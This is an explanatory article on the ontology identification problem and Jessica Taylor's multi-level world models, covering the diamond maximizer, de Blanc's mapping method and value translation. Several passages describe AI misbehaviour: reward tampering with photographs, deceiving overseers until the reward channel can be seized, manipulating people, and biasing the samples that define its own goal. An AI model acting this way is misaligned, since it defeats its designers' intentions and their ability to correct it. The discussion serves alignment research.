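# Jessica Taylor's Multi-Level World Models: Keeping an Agent's Values When Its Picture of the World Changes

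## How a goal can lose its meaning when an agent learns new physics

A multi-level world model represents the world at several levels of abstraction, such as diamonds, atoms, and nuclei, and lets an agent reason at whichever level suits the task. In December 2015 Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that studies the safety of advanced AI, suggested that an artificial agent with a goal about physical things would need something like this. Otherwise, the goal might lose its meaning as the agent learned new physics. Researchers call the underlying difficulty the ontology identification problem, which is the problem of making a goal refer to the intended things in the world when nobody knows in advance how the agent will represent the world, or when that representation changes.

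An agent's ontology is the kinds of things and states in its model of the world, together with the rules by which those states change and produce observations. Pärnpuu (2016) notes in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, a philosophy thesis from the University of Tartu, that philosophers also use the word for the study of what exists. A nineteenth-century chemist's ontology contains indivisible atoms and the bonds between them. An ontology shift is a change in an agent's ontology, such as replacing those atoms with nuclei and electrons.

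The agent also has a utility function, a rule that scores how good each possible history of the world is, and it picks the actions with the highest expected score. The obvious way to write this rule is in terms of the agent's existing ontology. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, Peter de Blanc (2011) gave the example of an agent that uses classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature. Temperature depends on the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to a quantum ontology that doesn't refer to atoms, it can no longer evaluate its utility function. De Blanc called this an ontological crisis and sketched a method for translating the old function into the new ontology.

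People go through something similar. Pärnpuu describes a devout Christian who loses her faith, finds that she still wants to help the poor, and has to ground that goal in a new view of the world. The analogy is a bit loose, because she can still tell who the poor are and has lost only her reasons for helping them. A closer analogy is a person who learns that everything consists of atoms and then wonders where love or people fit in.

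### The diamond maximizer

Most human goals are hard to define in any ontology, so it is difficult to tell how much of the problem comes from the change of ontology itself. For this reason, in *Diamond maximizer* (2015), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, picked a goal that looks easy to define. He imagined an agent whose only goal is to make as much diamond as possible. The amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms, and a history of the world scores higher the longer its carbon atoms spend bonded this way.

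The agent gets unlimited computing power. In the "unreflective" version, it also runs on a computer sealed off from the rest of the universe and meets no other agents that might predict its choices. Yudkowsky thought it plausible that the main difficulty left was ontology identification. Even with these simplifications, nobody could write the program. If that is right, the complexity of human values can't be the only reason it is hard to give a machine the goal one intends.

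The fullest account of what goes wrong is Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, a page on a website that Yudkowsky started for explaining such topics. It separates two difficulties:

- **Unknown substrate.** We may not know what diamonds are ultimately made of. A carbon atom is an atom whose nucleus has six protons, and a proton consists of quarks, but there may be something beneath quarks that no physicist has found.
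- **Unknown representation.** We may know exactly what diamonds are and still not know where they sit inside the agent's model.

The unknown representation is easiest to see in AIXI, an idealized agent devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXI treats every possible computer program as a candidate explanation of its surroundings. Each program takes the agent's actions as input and outputs predicted observations and rewards. AIXI gives shorter programs more weight at the start and eliminates programs that make wrong predictions. It then takes the actions with the highest expected reward under the remaining programs.

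A programmer can interpret the output of such a program, because it has to match the bits from a webcam, but doesn't know what happens inside. Even if the best program contained a model of the world accurate to the atom, there would be no general rule for finding the carbon in it. Arbital gives a more extreme example, a program that predicts well because it simulates a whole universe in which a superintelligent civilization has evolved, and uses that civilization's predictions. To count diamonds with this program, the programmer would have to decode the civilization's thoughts and hope that it had a concept of diamond. In MIRI's research agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) listed the general question as an open technical problem and also asked which types of world model would allow an answer.

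### An agent that can only conceive of atoms

Programmers can avoid the unknown representation by forcing every hypothesis into a format they can read. Arbital describes an agent built this way, AIXI-atomic, whose programmers live around 1900 and know about atoms but not nuclei. Every universe the agent can conceive of is a large collection of classical atoms. Each atom is a record containing its element number (6 for carbon) and a list of the atoms it bonds with. The utility function counts the type-6 records whose list contains exactly four other type-6 records. Since all hypotheses share this format, the count works on any future the agent can imagine.

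The thought experiment assumes that the programmers have patched the rules of classical physics until they reproduce everything anyone has observed so far. The patches are needed because classical physics failed even on ordinary phenomena. For example, it implied that a hot object should radiate without limit at short wavelengths, a problem known as the ultraviolet catastrophe. Because a simulation of atoms doesn't show where the agent is, the thought experiment also assumes that each simulated universe contains exactly one computer of the right kind, and that the agent has a fixed function for turning simulated light on its webcam into predicted webcam data.

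The agent then works in a cycle:

1. It starts with a probability for each atomic universe.
2. It compares the webcam data that each universe predicts with the data that arrive, and updates the probabilities.
3. For each available action it adds up the diamond expected to follow, weighting each universe by its probability.
4. It takes the action with the highest total over some finite stretch of future.

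This works until the agent sees the results of nuclear and quantum experiments. A human chemist would conclude that a carbon atom is a nucleus with six protons, plus some electrons, and would still want diamonds. AIXI-atomic can't reach that conclusion because none of its hypotheses contain nuclei. It can only shift probability from some atomic universes to others.

Hypotheses that describe an ordinary universe of atoms mispredict one experiment after another, and their probability collapses. The hypothesis that survives describes a universe of classical atoms containing an enormous computer, also made of classical atoms, which simulates quantum physics and feeds the results to the agent's webcam. This hypothesis starts with very little probability because it is complicated, but that penalty applies only once, while its rivals lose probability with every new result. It eventually becomes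 the most probable because the agent has no better hypothesis to consider.

On this hypothesis, the carbon we know, in jewellery and drill bits, is only a pattern in the workings of the giant computer. It has no type-6 record, so the utility function gives it no value. The records that do count belong to the supposed outer universe, where the computer stands. AIXI-atomic will therefore choose its actions to increase the amount of diamond in a universe that doesn't exist. Arbital concedes that it's not obvious what the agent would actually do, but it would have no particular reason to make diamonds here.

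It doesn't help to let the agent believe in nuclei while leaving its utility function alone. Suppose that the function gives the same score, say zero, to every universe in which it finds no type-6 records. Write P(h) for the probability of hypothesis h, and U(h, a) for the diamond that the function counts if h is true and the agent takes action a. The agent's preference between two actions a and b then depends on

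EU(a) − EU(b) = Σ P(h) × [U(h, a) − U(h, b)],

where the sum runs over all hypotheses. For every universe made of quarks the bracket is zero, whatever the agent does. If the agent is 99.9999 per cent sure that it lives in such a universe, the remaining one in a million settles all its choices. "Caring" about fundamental carbon means no more than this: only there do the agent's actions make a difference to its score. The agent can know perfectly well what the world is like and behave as if it didn't.

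We would want the agent to redefine "carbon atom" as "nucleus with six protons" and carry on, a step Arbital calls utility rebinding. According to the Arbital page, there were no candidate formulas for it. Even the informal version requires deciding what counts as carbon. Carbon-14, for example, forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons. Yudkowsky's definition includes it by allowing any number of neutrons, but only someone who had heard of neutrons could have written that clause. Programmers today likewise can't write such a clause for whatever may lie beneath quantum fields.

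### Goals about what the agent sees

A simple way to avoid the crisis is to define the agent's utility function over sequences of sensory input. The agent's sensors keep delivering the same kinds of signal even when its theories change, so the function stays well defined however its physics changes. De Blanc notes that AIXI does this by maximizing the values in its reward channel. He finds this unsatisfactory because the people who build an agent want changes in the world, and the signal is only a proxy for those.

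An agent that wants its webcam to show diamonds can achieve this goal with pictures of diamonds. Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, makes the same point with an agent that earns reward whenever smiling human faces appear on its video feed. If the agent is good at earning reward, it will very likely put a photograph of many smiling faces in front of the camera and make sure it stays there.

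Having people hand out the reward, and withhold it when they catch the agent tampering, may work for a time. But it also gives a capable agent a motive to keep them happy until it can take over the reward channel for good. Better sensors only make deception harder. The agent pursues the real goal only as long as achieving it is the easiest way to get the signal, and designers are poor judges of what is easiest. Soares illustrates this with an evolutionary search, reported by Jon Bird and Paul Layzell in 2002, that was meant to design an oscillator. It instead turned the tracks on its circuit board into a radio that amplified signals from nearby computers.

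Sensory data can also serve as evidence about what a goal refers to, though. Paul Christiano, another AI alignment researcher, argued this in comments on the Arbital page. The page had considered letting a confused agent ask its programmers, but objected that the agent might no longer know what a programmer was, because its instructions mention carbon-based programmers and it can find only quantum fields. Christiano replied that the agent would have learned what "programmer" means from its perceptions in the first place, and that the same mechanism could learn it again under the new physics.

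Christiano was still unconvinced six months later. He wrote that the diamond example was so easy that it tempted people to write out a model of the world by hand and point to the diamond in it, a strategy that everyone already regarded as a dead end for real systems. The objection applies to AIXI-atomic, which is only a hand-written model. It is weaker against the unknown representation, because an agent that has learned what diamonds are still needs a goal that refers to what it has learned. Christiano granted that there was some real problem in getting agents to care about things in the world, but he thought the diamond example was a very strange way to approach it.

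### Trouble before any new physics

Arbital argues that the problem would arise long before a machine overturns the Standard Model. No agent with limited computing power would track the world atom by atom. It would think about wings when designing an aeroplane and about atoms when doing chemistry, and it would store each in whatever form reduced the computation needed.

Suppose the programmers have shown such an agent graphite and diamond through its webcam, watched which parts of its model responded, and tied the goal to those parts. Then the agent finds a more efficient way to represent crystals and reorganizes its memory. Neither diamonds nor the agent's theory of physics has changed, but the goal now refers to the wrong part of the model or to nothing. Any agent that improves its own model is likely to make many discoveries like this, even without any new physics experiments.

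Arbital allows that the problem could be manageable if programmers can read the agent's updates as fast as it makes them, or if its representation is known and doesn't change suddenly. Pärnpuu similarly argued that the problem had not yet affected working systems in 2016 because programmers either fixed the underlying structure themselves or kept control of the learning and tested the result. Later writers have focused on the unknown representation. *Deconfusing ontology in AI alignment* defines ontology identification as the problem of eliciting the ontology from a neural network, without mentioning new physics.

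### Taylor and the forum

Taylor came to the question from work on learning human preferences. MIRI's *July 2015 Newsletter* (2015) introduced her as a new hire. Under a $227,212 grant, she would work with Owain Evans of the Future of Humanity Institute on algorithms that infer what people want from their behavior, even when it is irrational. By late November MIRI (2015) was describing her as a research fellow and announcing her paper on "quantilizers", a proposed safer alternative to agents that maximize.

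Taylor published her thoughts on ontology on the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum, a site for technical discussion of the problems on MIRI's research agenda. The forum opened to the public in March 2015 after some months of private use, according to MIRI's *Introducing Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum* (2015). According to the forum's welcome post, *Welcome, new contributors!*, many early users came from a closed email group on decision theory or from the group blog Less Wrong. Users posted half-finished ideas on the forum and argued about them in the comments.

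In a December 2015 post, Taylor asked how an AI might learn human values by observing people and then act on them with full autonomy. She warned readers that her concrete models were almost certainly wrong. People hold their values in a human ontology, while a very capable AI would plan in its own, so something has to connect the two. Her formal model gave the human and the AI each a single flat set of world states, which she called unrealistic because she expected both human and AI concepts to have some multi-level structure. When Christiano questioned her approach in the comments, she replied that she wanted at least one concrete multi-level model that would keep its concept of diamond while it learned new physics, which she didn't yet have.

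## Translating values from one model of the world into another

Without a multi-level model, an agent can try to keep its goal through an ontology shift by using an ontology mapping, a function that takes each state or history in one ontology to its counterpart, or likely counterparts, in another. The agent can then keep its old utility function by translating states or histories from its new ontology into the old one and scoring them there. Pärnpuu credits de Blanc with first defining the ontology identification problem, and the method de Blanc sketched is a way to find such a mapping. Taylor later asked how good a mapping would have to be for an AI to pursue human values with it, and her answer made her quite pessimistic.

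### De Blanc's corridor

De Blanc assumed that programmers had written the agent's first ontology by hand and understood it. He worked with finite state models, which have a fixed number of states that the agent doesn't observe directly. At each step the agent acts, and the model moves to a new state that depends on the action and the previous state. The new state produces a signal for the agent's sensors. For each action x, a matrix Tˣ contains the probabilities of moving from any state to any other. Another matrix, A, contains the probability that each state produces each signal. The agent's actions and sensors stay the same when its ontology changes.

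The mapping φ gives, for each state of the new ontology O₁, a probability distribution over the states of the old ontology O₀. It runs from new to old because the agent needs values for the new states and only the old states have them. The value of a new state is the average value of the old states, weighted by the probabilities φ gives them.

De Blanc wanted φ to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on how their states were labelled. If the models are the same apart from their labels, φ should match each state with its counterpart, and if they are nearly the same, it should come close to doing this. He reasoned that two models of the same reality should resemble that reality and therefore each other. That's plausible for small corrections, but less so for a jump from classical to quantum physics, where both models may predict well and still have little structure in common.

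To choose φ, he added a second function, φ⁻¹, which goes from old to new and need not be a true inverse. He then asked that each model be able to simulate the other. Suppose the agent wants to know what an action does in the new model. It can translate the current state into the old model, apply the old transition matrix and translate the result back. The answer should be close to the new model's own prediction. The same should hold in the other direction, and the two models should also predict similar signals. De Blanc measured the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence D, which is zero when two probability distributions agree and grows as one becomes a worse approximation of the other. The best pair of functions minimizes

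Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹).

The two sensor terms here follow Taylor's description in words, because the printed formula has an extra factor in each term that would make the matrices impossible to multiply.

He tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four locations. It can move left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or at neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end, which scores 1, while everywhere else scores 0. Then it discovers that the corridor has five locations. De Blanc ran a hill-climbing search, which starts from random values and keeps making small improvements. The search got stuck at several different solutions. This is the best from ten runs:

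| Location in the new model | Counterpart in the old model | Translated score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 (probability 0.503) or 3 (probability 0.496) | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 | 1 |

The agent still wants to stand at the right end, as it should. De Blanc also observed that translating to the other model and back nearly recovers the original state. This overstates the recovery for the middle of the new corridor, which returns as itself with a probability of only 0.276 and otherwise nearly always as one of its neighbours. The loss does no harm here because the goal concerns the end. But if the goal had been to stand in the second location from the left, the same mapping would assign a value of 1 to the new second location and about 0.5 to the middle one. The original goal doesn't determine whether the middle should be worth half.

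The example is also easy because the right end has its own sensor signal in both models, so the sensor terms alone can match it correctly. A diamond maximizer has no signal that appears only when there is diamond, so its mapping would have to rely much more on how the states behave.

De Blanc called his method ad hoc and acknowledged that it works only for finite state models and takes too much computation for large ones. He left continuous models, time steps of different sizes, and new sensors or motors for others to handle. Sometimes scientists have already worked out how two models connect. Pärnpuu mentions the molecular theory of heat, where a "bridge law" connects a category in one theory with a category in another. With a bridge law, moving a goal between models should be fairly straightforward. De Blanc's method is for an agent that has to find the connection itself.

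### Taylor's vacuum cleaner

In *A sketch of a value learning sovereign* (2015), Taylor faced a harder version of the problem, because nobody has written down the ontology in which people hold their values. The AI has to infer it from what they do. Her model uses a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard framework in which an agent repeatedly acts, changes the state of the world and receives an observation that may reveal only part of it. An ontology in this model consists of:

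- a set of possible world states;
- a probability distribution over the initial state;
- a transition function, which gives the probabilities of the next state for each current state and action;
- an observation function, which gives the probabilities of what the agent observes in each state.

The human and the AI share the same actions and observations but may have different ontologies. Each history, meaning a whole sequence of states, has a utility between 0 and 1.

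Taylor's example, modelled on one in the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, is a vacuum cleaner in a row of ten rooms. It starts in a random room, and each room has a 50 per cent chance of being clean. The cleaner can go left, go right or suck up dirt, which works nine times out of ten. It observes only whether its current room is clean. The utility function counts the clean rooms at every step and gives each step 0.99 times the weight of the one before. A history in which all ten rooms are always clean therefore scores 10 / (1 − 0.99) = 1,000. Dividing scores by 1,000 would fit them to the scale. Since the function also counts rooms the cleaner can't see, tampering with the dirt sensor wouldn't raise the score.

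A state specifies the cleaner's location and which rooms are clean, so there are 10 × 2¹⁰ = 10,240 possible states. In de Blanc's format, each of the three actions would need a matrix with more than 100 million entries. Taylor instead wrote the whole ontology as a short program.

The AI sees the sequence of actions and observations as a person operates the cleaner. From this it has to work out the person's ontology and utility function, along with a behavioral model, which describes how the person acts on them and allows for mistakes. Taylor warned that many combinations may fit the same data. If the person never cleans the tenth room, for example, they may not care about it, they may believe there are only nine rooms, or they may keep forgetting. Watching for longer might not reveal which.

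Taylor kept the person's ontology separate from the AI's rather than assume that the person already thinks in the AI's ontology. According to her, the value-learning algorithms of the time made that assumption, including inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a goal from behavior. She found the assumption psychologically implausible. People who get a calculation wrong because they have never heard of quantum physics aren't showing a preference for the wrong answer. In the illustration, an AI that made the assumption and knew about all ten rooms would conclude that the person doesn't care about the tenth. To avoid this, it would have to explain the person's mistake in so much detail that the explanation would include the person's ontology anyway.

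### Three ways to plan

Once the AI has inferred the person's ontology and values, Taylor saw three ways for it to choose a plan:

1. **Imitation.** It does what the behavioral model predicts that the person would do.
2. **Planning in the human's ontology.** It searches for the plan with the highest expected utility according to the person's own picture of the world.
3. **Planning in the AI's ontology.** It translates the person's utility function into its own ontology and searches for the best plan there.

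Taylor thought imitation was not too interesting by itself, though other designs might use it as a component. Planning in the human's ontology does use the AI's greater ability to search. Her example is a Boolean satisfiability problem, which involves finding true-or-false values that make a logical formula true. A person may be unable to find a solution but still be able to check one. But the AI evaluates every plan with the person's predictions. If a plan uses nanotechnology and the person's ontology doesn't predict that nanotechnology does anything, the plan will seem to achieve very little.

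The AI uses its better predictions only when it plans in its own ontology. In the vacuum cleaner example, suppose that cleaning room 3 blows dust into room 4, and that the AI knows this but the person doesn't. An AI that plans in the human's ontology could clean room 4 before room 3 and count both as clean, because that ontology doesn't include dust moving between rooms. An AI that plans in its own ontology would clean room 3 first. However, its histories may describe amounts of dust, while the person's utility function is defined over rooms that are either clean or dirty.

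Taylor bridged this gap with a probabilistic mapping φ from the AI's histories to the human's:

φ: Ω_AI → ΔΩ_H

U_AI(ω_AI) = E[U_H(φ(ω_AI))]

Here Ω_AI and Ω_H are the sets of histories that the two ontologies allow, and ΔΩ_H is the set of probability distributions over the human's histories. The utility of a history in the AI's ontology is the expected human utility of the history it maps to. Suppose a history ends with a thin film of dust in room 4, and φ maps it to a human history with utility 0.9 with 70 per cent probability and to one with utility 0.8 with 30 per cent probability. The AI then assigns it a utility of 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.87. De Blanc's formula works the same way for single states, and Taylor cited his paper for a way to find the mapping.

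Translation only extends the values the person already has. Taylor pointed out that a utility function tied to a human ontology can't express truly terminal goals. People would have to clarify their concepts and form preferences about the new ones to find out what they would want on reflection. The formula has no step for this.

Commenting on the post, Christiano was much more optimistic about imitation than about translated values. Taylor partly came to agree with him. She began to look for a variation on planning in the human's ontology that would use the AI's predictions without using its internal representation, but she hadn't worked one out.

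### Why the mapping has to be almost perfect

Taylor argued that planning with translated values would require a very powerful and reliable mapping, partly because it would have to handle abstract concepts. In her example, each state in the human's ontology has a field recording how much autonomy the person has. If the AI manipulates the person, the mapping should produce a state in which this field is low. This seems far harder than recognizing diamonds, and Taylor added that value-laden concepts such as autonomy may not be useful for prediction. An AI that learns its concepts by predicting the world may then have nothing that corresponds to them. De Blanc's criterion wouldn't help much, because it rewards a mapping for getting behavior and observations right, and a person whom the AI has skilfully manipulated may observe exactly what a free person would.

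The other part concerns how the AI uses the mapping. It searches possible histories for the one with the highest score, so if an error gives a terrible history the top score, the AI will choose that history. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the AI can bring about any of a million histories. The mapping scores 999,999 of them correctly, and the best of these is worth 0.90. In the remaining history, the AI has taken every important decision out of people's hands. On reflection, people would give this history 0, but the mapping mistakes it for one in which they have plenty of autonomy and gives it 0.95.

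Averaged over all the histories, the error is less than one millionth. An AI that picked a history at random would almost never pick the misscored one, but an AI that picks the history with the highest score will pick it every time. An error in the other direction does much less harm. If the mapping wrongly gave 0 to the best history, the AI would choose the second best, which might be worth 0.89.

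A wider search makes this worse. If each history independently has a one-in-a-million chance of such an error, the chance of at least one error is about 63 per cent among a million histories and over 99.99 per cent among ten million.

The illustration makes it too easy for one error to change the AI's choice, because a real plan usually leads to a range of possible histories. Suppose the AI's best plan for reaching the wrongly mapped history has a 10 per cent chance of success and otherwise leads to a history worth 0.5. That plan scores 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.545 and loses to the plan worth 0.90. One error is therefore enough to change the AI's choice only if the AI can reach the wrongly mapped history fairly reliably. Taylor said only that one error "may" be sufficient. Still, a very capable AI could bring about manipulation on purpose.

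In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) described a similar failure in an AI that plans using predicted camera images. Its search can find futures that look great on camera but are catastrophic.

Asking people to check the plan doesn't solve the problem either. They could predict the plan's results using their own ontology, but they would miss anything it leaves out, as in the nanotechnology case. Or the AI could predict the results in its own ontology and translate them for people. This might expose a mistake about what people value, but the translation relies on the same mapping, and Taylor thought errors in the mapping were the more likely failure.

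The AI could also consider several mappings, each leading to a different utility function. Taylor discussed combining these functions by a vote weighted by their probability, which she expected to work only if they were roughly centred on an acceptable one. She also considered a minimax rule, under which the AI would choose a policy that scores decently on all of them, and at least as well as shutting down. In the illustration, a single alternative mapping that scored the bad history 0 could rule it out. But if every mapping counts manipulation as freedom, the rule gives no protection. Taylor acknowledged that minimax has problems but found it plausible that some variant would work.

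A more recent treatment puts the demand for reliability into an assumption. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, represent a person's ontology as a set of features, such as how scary a story is, and the person's values as a weighted sum of their strengths. An ontology translation is then a linear function Ψ that turns the AI's features, λ̂, into the person's, λ:

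Ψ ∘ λ̂ = λ.

This has to hold exactly for every possible course of events. Lang and Forré also require that Ψ turn the AI's estimate of what the person believes into what the person really believes. Under these conditions, and with sufficiently varied feedback, one can recover the person's values using the AI's features alone, without knowing Ψ.

Lang and Forré assume that such a translation exists for a very capable AI. They point to evidence that large AI models represent many human concepts linearly. This evidence makes an approximate translation more believable, but an AI that searches for the highest score needs a translation that also holds in the strange cases its search finds.

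### One level at a time

In a later essay, *A case for AI alignment being difficult*, Taylor still thought it hard to say what an AI should aim for in its own world model to pursue a human's goal. She wrote that the theory of such translations "has not been worked out in detail". A translation would also have to account for differences in point of view. If Alice wants good food in her stomach, Bob has to convert that into a goal about Alice's stomach rather than his own. This conversion is harder the more a goal depends on the details of someone's mind, as goals involving taste in art do. Taylor compared the missing theory to relativity in physics, which translates positions and velocities between frames of reference.

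Taylor already suspected in 2015 that treating ontology identification as a mapping of states was a mistake. She wrote that this framing has "some theoretical problems", which she hoped to discuss in a future post, but she didn't name them. She did name a flaw in her own model besides its flat set of states. Like AIXI, it puts the agent outside the world it reasons about.

The vacuum cleaner example shows the drawback of flat models. The person's states contain only rooms and their cleanliness. If the AI replaces them with states made up entirely of dust particles, its ontology no longer includes "clean", which can be recovered only through φ. The mapping then has to define every human concept in terms of particles, even "room", about which the person and the AI never disagreed.

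## What a multi-level world model would have to do

With a multi-level model, the AI that runs the vacuum cleaner could keep the concepts "room" and "clean" when it learned about dust particles, and add the particles at a lower level. Taylor described the idea in a comment replying to Christiano under her December 2015 post. The model would hold concepts at different levels of abstraction, and its high-level facts would probably not be a function of the low-level ones. Her test was whether the model preserves the concept "diamond" as it learns new physics.

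That is nearly all she wrote about it, and she gave no learning rule or formula. The future post on the problems with mapping states doesn't seem to have appeared. LessWrong's *Ontology* index has only the December post under her name, and its *Ontological Crisis* index has nothing by her.

### Why coarse-graining isn't enough

The simplest way to connect two levels is coarse-graining, which defines each high-level fact as a fixed function of low-level facts. The temperature of a simple gas is an example:

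T = (2 / 3k) × average kinetic energy of the atoms,

where k is a constant of nature. Many different arrangements of moving atoms have the same temperature, but no arrangement has two.

Taylor thought that coarse-grained facts alone would not be enough. She didn't explain why, but one likely reason is that a function can't be computed without its inputs. De Blanc's temperature-keeping agent got stuck when its new physics had no atoms whose motion it could average. Someone could write a new function for the new physics, but if "temperature" means only the output of the old function, the agent can't tell whether the new function gives the same quantity or a different one with the same name.

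People had thermometers long before physicists explained heat by the motion of molecules. They knew that ice melts at the same reading every time and that a hot stone warms cold water, so they could check the molecular theory against these facts. An agent could check theories about diamonds in the same way if its model stored high-level facts, such as which stones scratch glass, separately from low-level ones. The agent would then learn, and could correct, the link between levels, meaning the part of the model that determines how facts at one level bear on facts at another.

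This is only a claim about how the agent should store what it knows, and it doesn't imply that a diamond is anything more than its atoms.

### Two levels and a half adder

The modest target set on Arbital was a purely theoretical description of how an agent could assign probabilities to models with at least two levels and switch between the levels in some meaningful way. This would count as major progress, since according to the page, nobody had proposed a way to do it even with infinite computing power. Researchers would then need a utility function that works on such a model, and after that a goal that reattaches itself when the model changes.

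A rough note on the page lists some requirements for a two-level version:

- The agent can leave most of the lower level blank and fill in only parts of it.
- The model can describe things that are uncertain.
- There is a general language for two-level models, with a prior over them (a starting probability for each) that the agent updates on evidence. One map that a programmer has made by hand doesn't count.

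A brief note on the page suggests half adders as a test case but doesn't develop the idea. LessWrong's copy of the page, *Ontology identification*, omits the note. A half adder is a small circuit that adds two binary digits. At the upper level, it is a box that turns 1 and 1 into 10, binary for two. At the lower level, it contains two logic gates. The XOR gate produces the right-hand digit and outputs 1 when exactly one input is 1. The AND gate produces the left-hand digit and outputs 1 when both inputs are 1.

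Anyone who only wants to add numbers can ignore the gates. But suppose one box turns 1 and 1 into 00. Nothing at the upper level explains this, but there is a simple explanation at the lower level, which is that the AND gate is broken. To find the fault, the agent has to model the inside of this box but not of the thousand others that work. It may be unsure whether the gate has failed for good or fails only when it's hot, so it needs probabilities. If it meets an unfamiliar kind of box, it can't rely on a ready-made diagram of a half adder and has to infer from the evidence both what the box computes and what is inside.

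### When the levels don't line up

*Embedded Agency* (Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, 2019) surveys the problems facing an agent that is part of the world it reasons about. Such an agent is smaller than its world, so it needs high-level concepts like tables and chairs. The survey lists multi-level modeling as an open problem, separate from ontological crises. The aim is to have several models of the same world at different levels of description and to move smoothly between them.

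Demski and Garrabrant compare this to having several Bayes nets (diagrams of variables linked by probabilities), some more accurate than others. An agent with limited computing power mostly has to use the less accurate nets and must decide when to switch to a better one. Demski and Garrabrant think standard probability theory doesn't give a very good account of how to do this. They cite Arbital on high-level models. MIRI's *Embedded Agency* reading list includes Taylor only for work on other subjects.

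Demski and Garrabrant also point out that models at different levels don't match perfectly and may seriously contradict each other. Strict coarse-graining rules this out, because the high-level facts follow from the low-level ones. But with the broken half adder, the upper level predicts 10 and the lower level predicts 00. They say a contradiction may be harmless, since high-level models are only approximations, or may mean that one of the models needs revision. They give no rule for telling these cases apart.

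A diamond maximizer would need such a rule. If it always trusted the lower level, it might conclude that diamonds don't exist once carbon atoms were no longer basic objects in its physics. If it always trusted the upper level, it could never learn that a stone it had taken for a diamond was really cubic zirconia.

*Embedded Agency* also suggests that people keep their values when their low-level picture of physics changes radically, because everything they value exists only in high-level models. This seems right about quantum mechanics, since people still loved their children after its discovery. The explanation doesn't cover changes at the high level, though *Embedded Agency* says in a footnote that it would be good to address those too. Pärnpuu's devout Christian is an example, since she lost her faith without learning any physics. Pärnpuu treats changes in the level of detail as only one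 category of ontology identification problem, and argues that different categories need different methods.

### A diamond made of carbon-14

An invented example shows how a multi-level model might pass Taylor's test. The design is an illustration and isn't hers. Suppose an agent's model has high-level states h, which include the amount of diamond in kilograms, and low-level states l, which describe atoms. The utility function U depends only on h. To evaluate an action a, the agent calculates

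EU(a) = Σ P(l | a) × P(h | l) × U(h),

where the sum runs over all pairs of h and l. P(l | a) comes from the agent's physics and is the probability of each low-level state if it takes the action. P(h | l) is the link, the probability of each high-level state given the low-level one.

Then the agent discovers nuclei and electrons. It replaces the low-level states and the physics, and the old link becomes useless because it refers to indivisible atoms. But U is unchanged, and the agent still has its high-level records. Suppose these include a thousand stones it has classified as diamond by their hardness and how they bend light. It examines the stones with its new instruments to see how they differ from glass and quartz, and finds nuclei with six protons, each bonded to four others like it. This gives it a new link between diamond and its low-level model, so it can use nuclear physics to make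 more diamond. AIXI-atomic had nothing to relearn from, because its only concept of diamond was a pattern of type-6 records.

The new link has a gap, however. Nearly all natural carbon nuclei have six or seven neutrons, while carbon-14 has eight. Suppose that none of the thousand stones contained a measurable amount of carbon-14. At least two links then fit everything the agent has seen:

- The broad link counts any nucleus with six protons as carbon.
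- The narrow link counts a nucleus with six protons as carbon only if it has at most seven neutrons.

The agent can now make either 10 kilograms of ordinary diamond or 15 kilograms of diamond from carbon-14. The carbon-14 stones are worth 15 on the broad link and nothing on the narrow one. If p is the probability of the broad link, and these are the only two candidates, the agent will choose carbon-14 when 15p is greater than 10, so when p is above two thirds. Its evidence E can't tell it what p should be. Both links give E the same probability, so by Bayes' rule

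P(broad | E) / P(narrow | E) = P(broad) / P(narrow).

The choice depends on the probabilities the agent started with. A prior that favours simple rules would favour the broad link, which has one fewer condition. Here the broad link agrees with Yudkowsky's definition of diamond, but a simpler rule may not always be the one the designers want.

The agent could make and test a carbon-14 stone, know everything about it, and still not know whether to count it as a diamond. The stone would start out about as hard as an ordinary diamond, but it would be about 17 per cent denser and radioactive, and half its carbon would turn into nitrogen in roughly 5,700 years. Jewellers use density to tell diamonds from imitations, so even high-level tests such as hardness and density would conflict.

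A written description of diamond doesn't avoid the difficulty. Arbital describes a hypothetical program that searches each new model for things made of six smaller things X, near six Y and six Z, and bound to four similar things in a tetrahedral structure. Programmers could rerun it whenever the model changes without knowing how the new model labels carbon. But taken literally, six electrons, six protons and six neutrons describe only carbon-12. The program would miss the roughly one in ninety carbon atoms that have a seventh neutron, which occur in every ordinary diamond.

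Arbital compares the question of whether carbon-14 counts as carbon to the question of whether a chimpanzee is a person. Someone may know exactly how a chimpanzee's brain differs from a human's and still have to decide how much to care about chimpanzees. Breaking a valued thing into parts creates such edge cases, and any new definition in terms of the parts settles them. The page therefore suggests separating out a formal problem, such as how an agent should redefine carbon if carbon-12 were the only isotope.

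For ambiguous cases, it recommends asking the programmers rather than averaging the possible answers, especially when the answers lead to different plans, as they do in the example. If the carbon-14 plan yielded only 8 kilograms, ordinary diamond would be the better choice under either link, and the agent wouldn't need to ask.

The agent in the illustration also still faces some of the danger of translating values. When it plans with its low-level physics, P(h | l) plays the same role as Taylor's ontology mapping φ, and a search for the highest-scoring plan may still pick one that scores well because of an error in P(h | l). High-level evidence lets the agent catch some of these errors, but only for the kinds of stone it has tested.

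Relearning also gives the agent a new way to cheat. If its future goal depends on which samples it learns from, it might add glass to the diamond samples, because glass is easier to make. Arbital's research agenda calls for an analysis showing that an agent wouldn't be motivated to influence how its goal gets identified. The agent would have to treat the boundaries of "diamond" as a historical fact that its future actions can't change.

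### Christiano's objections

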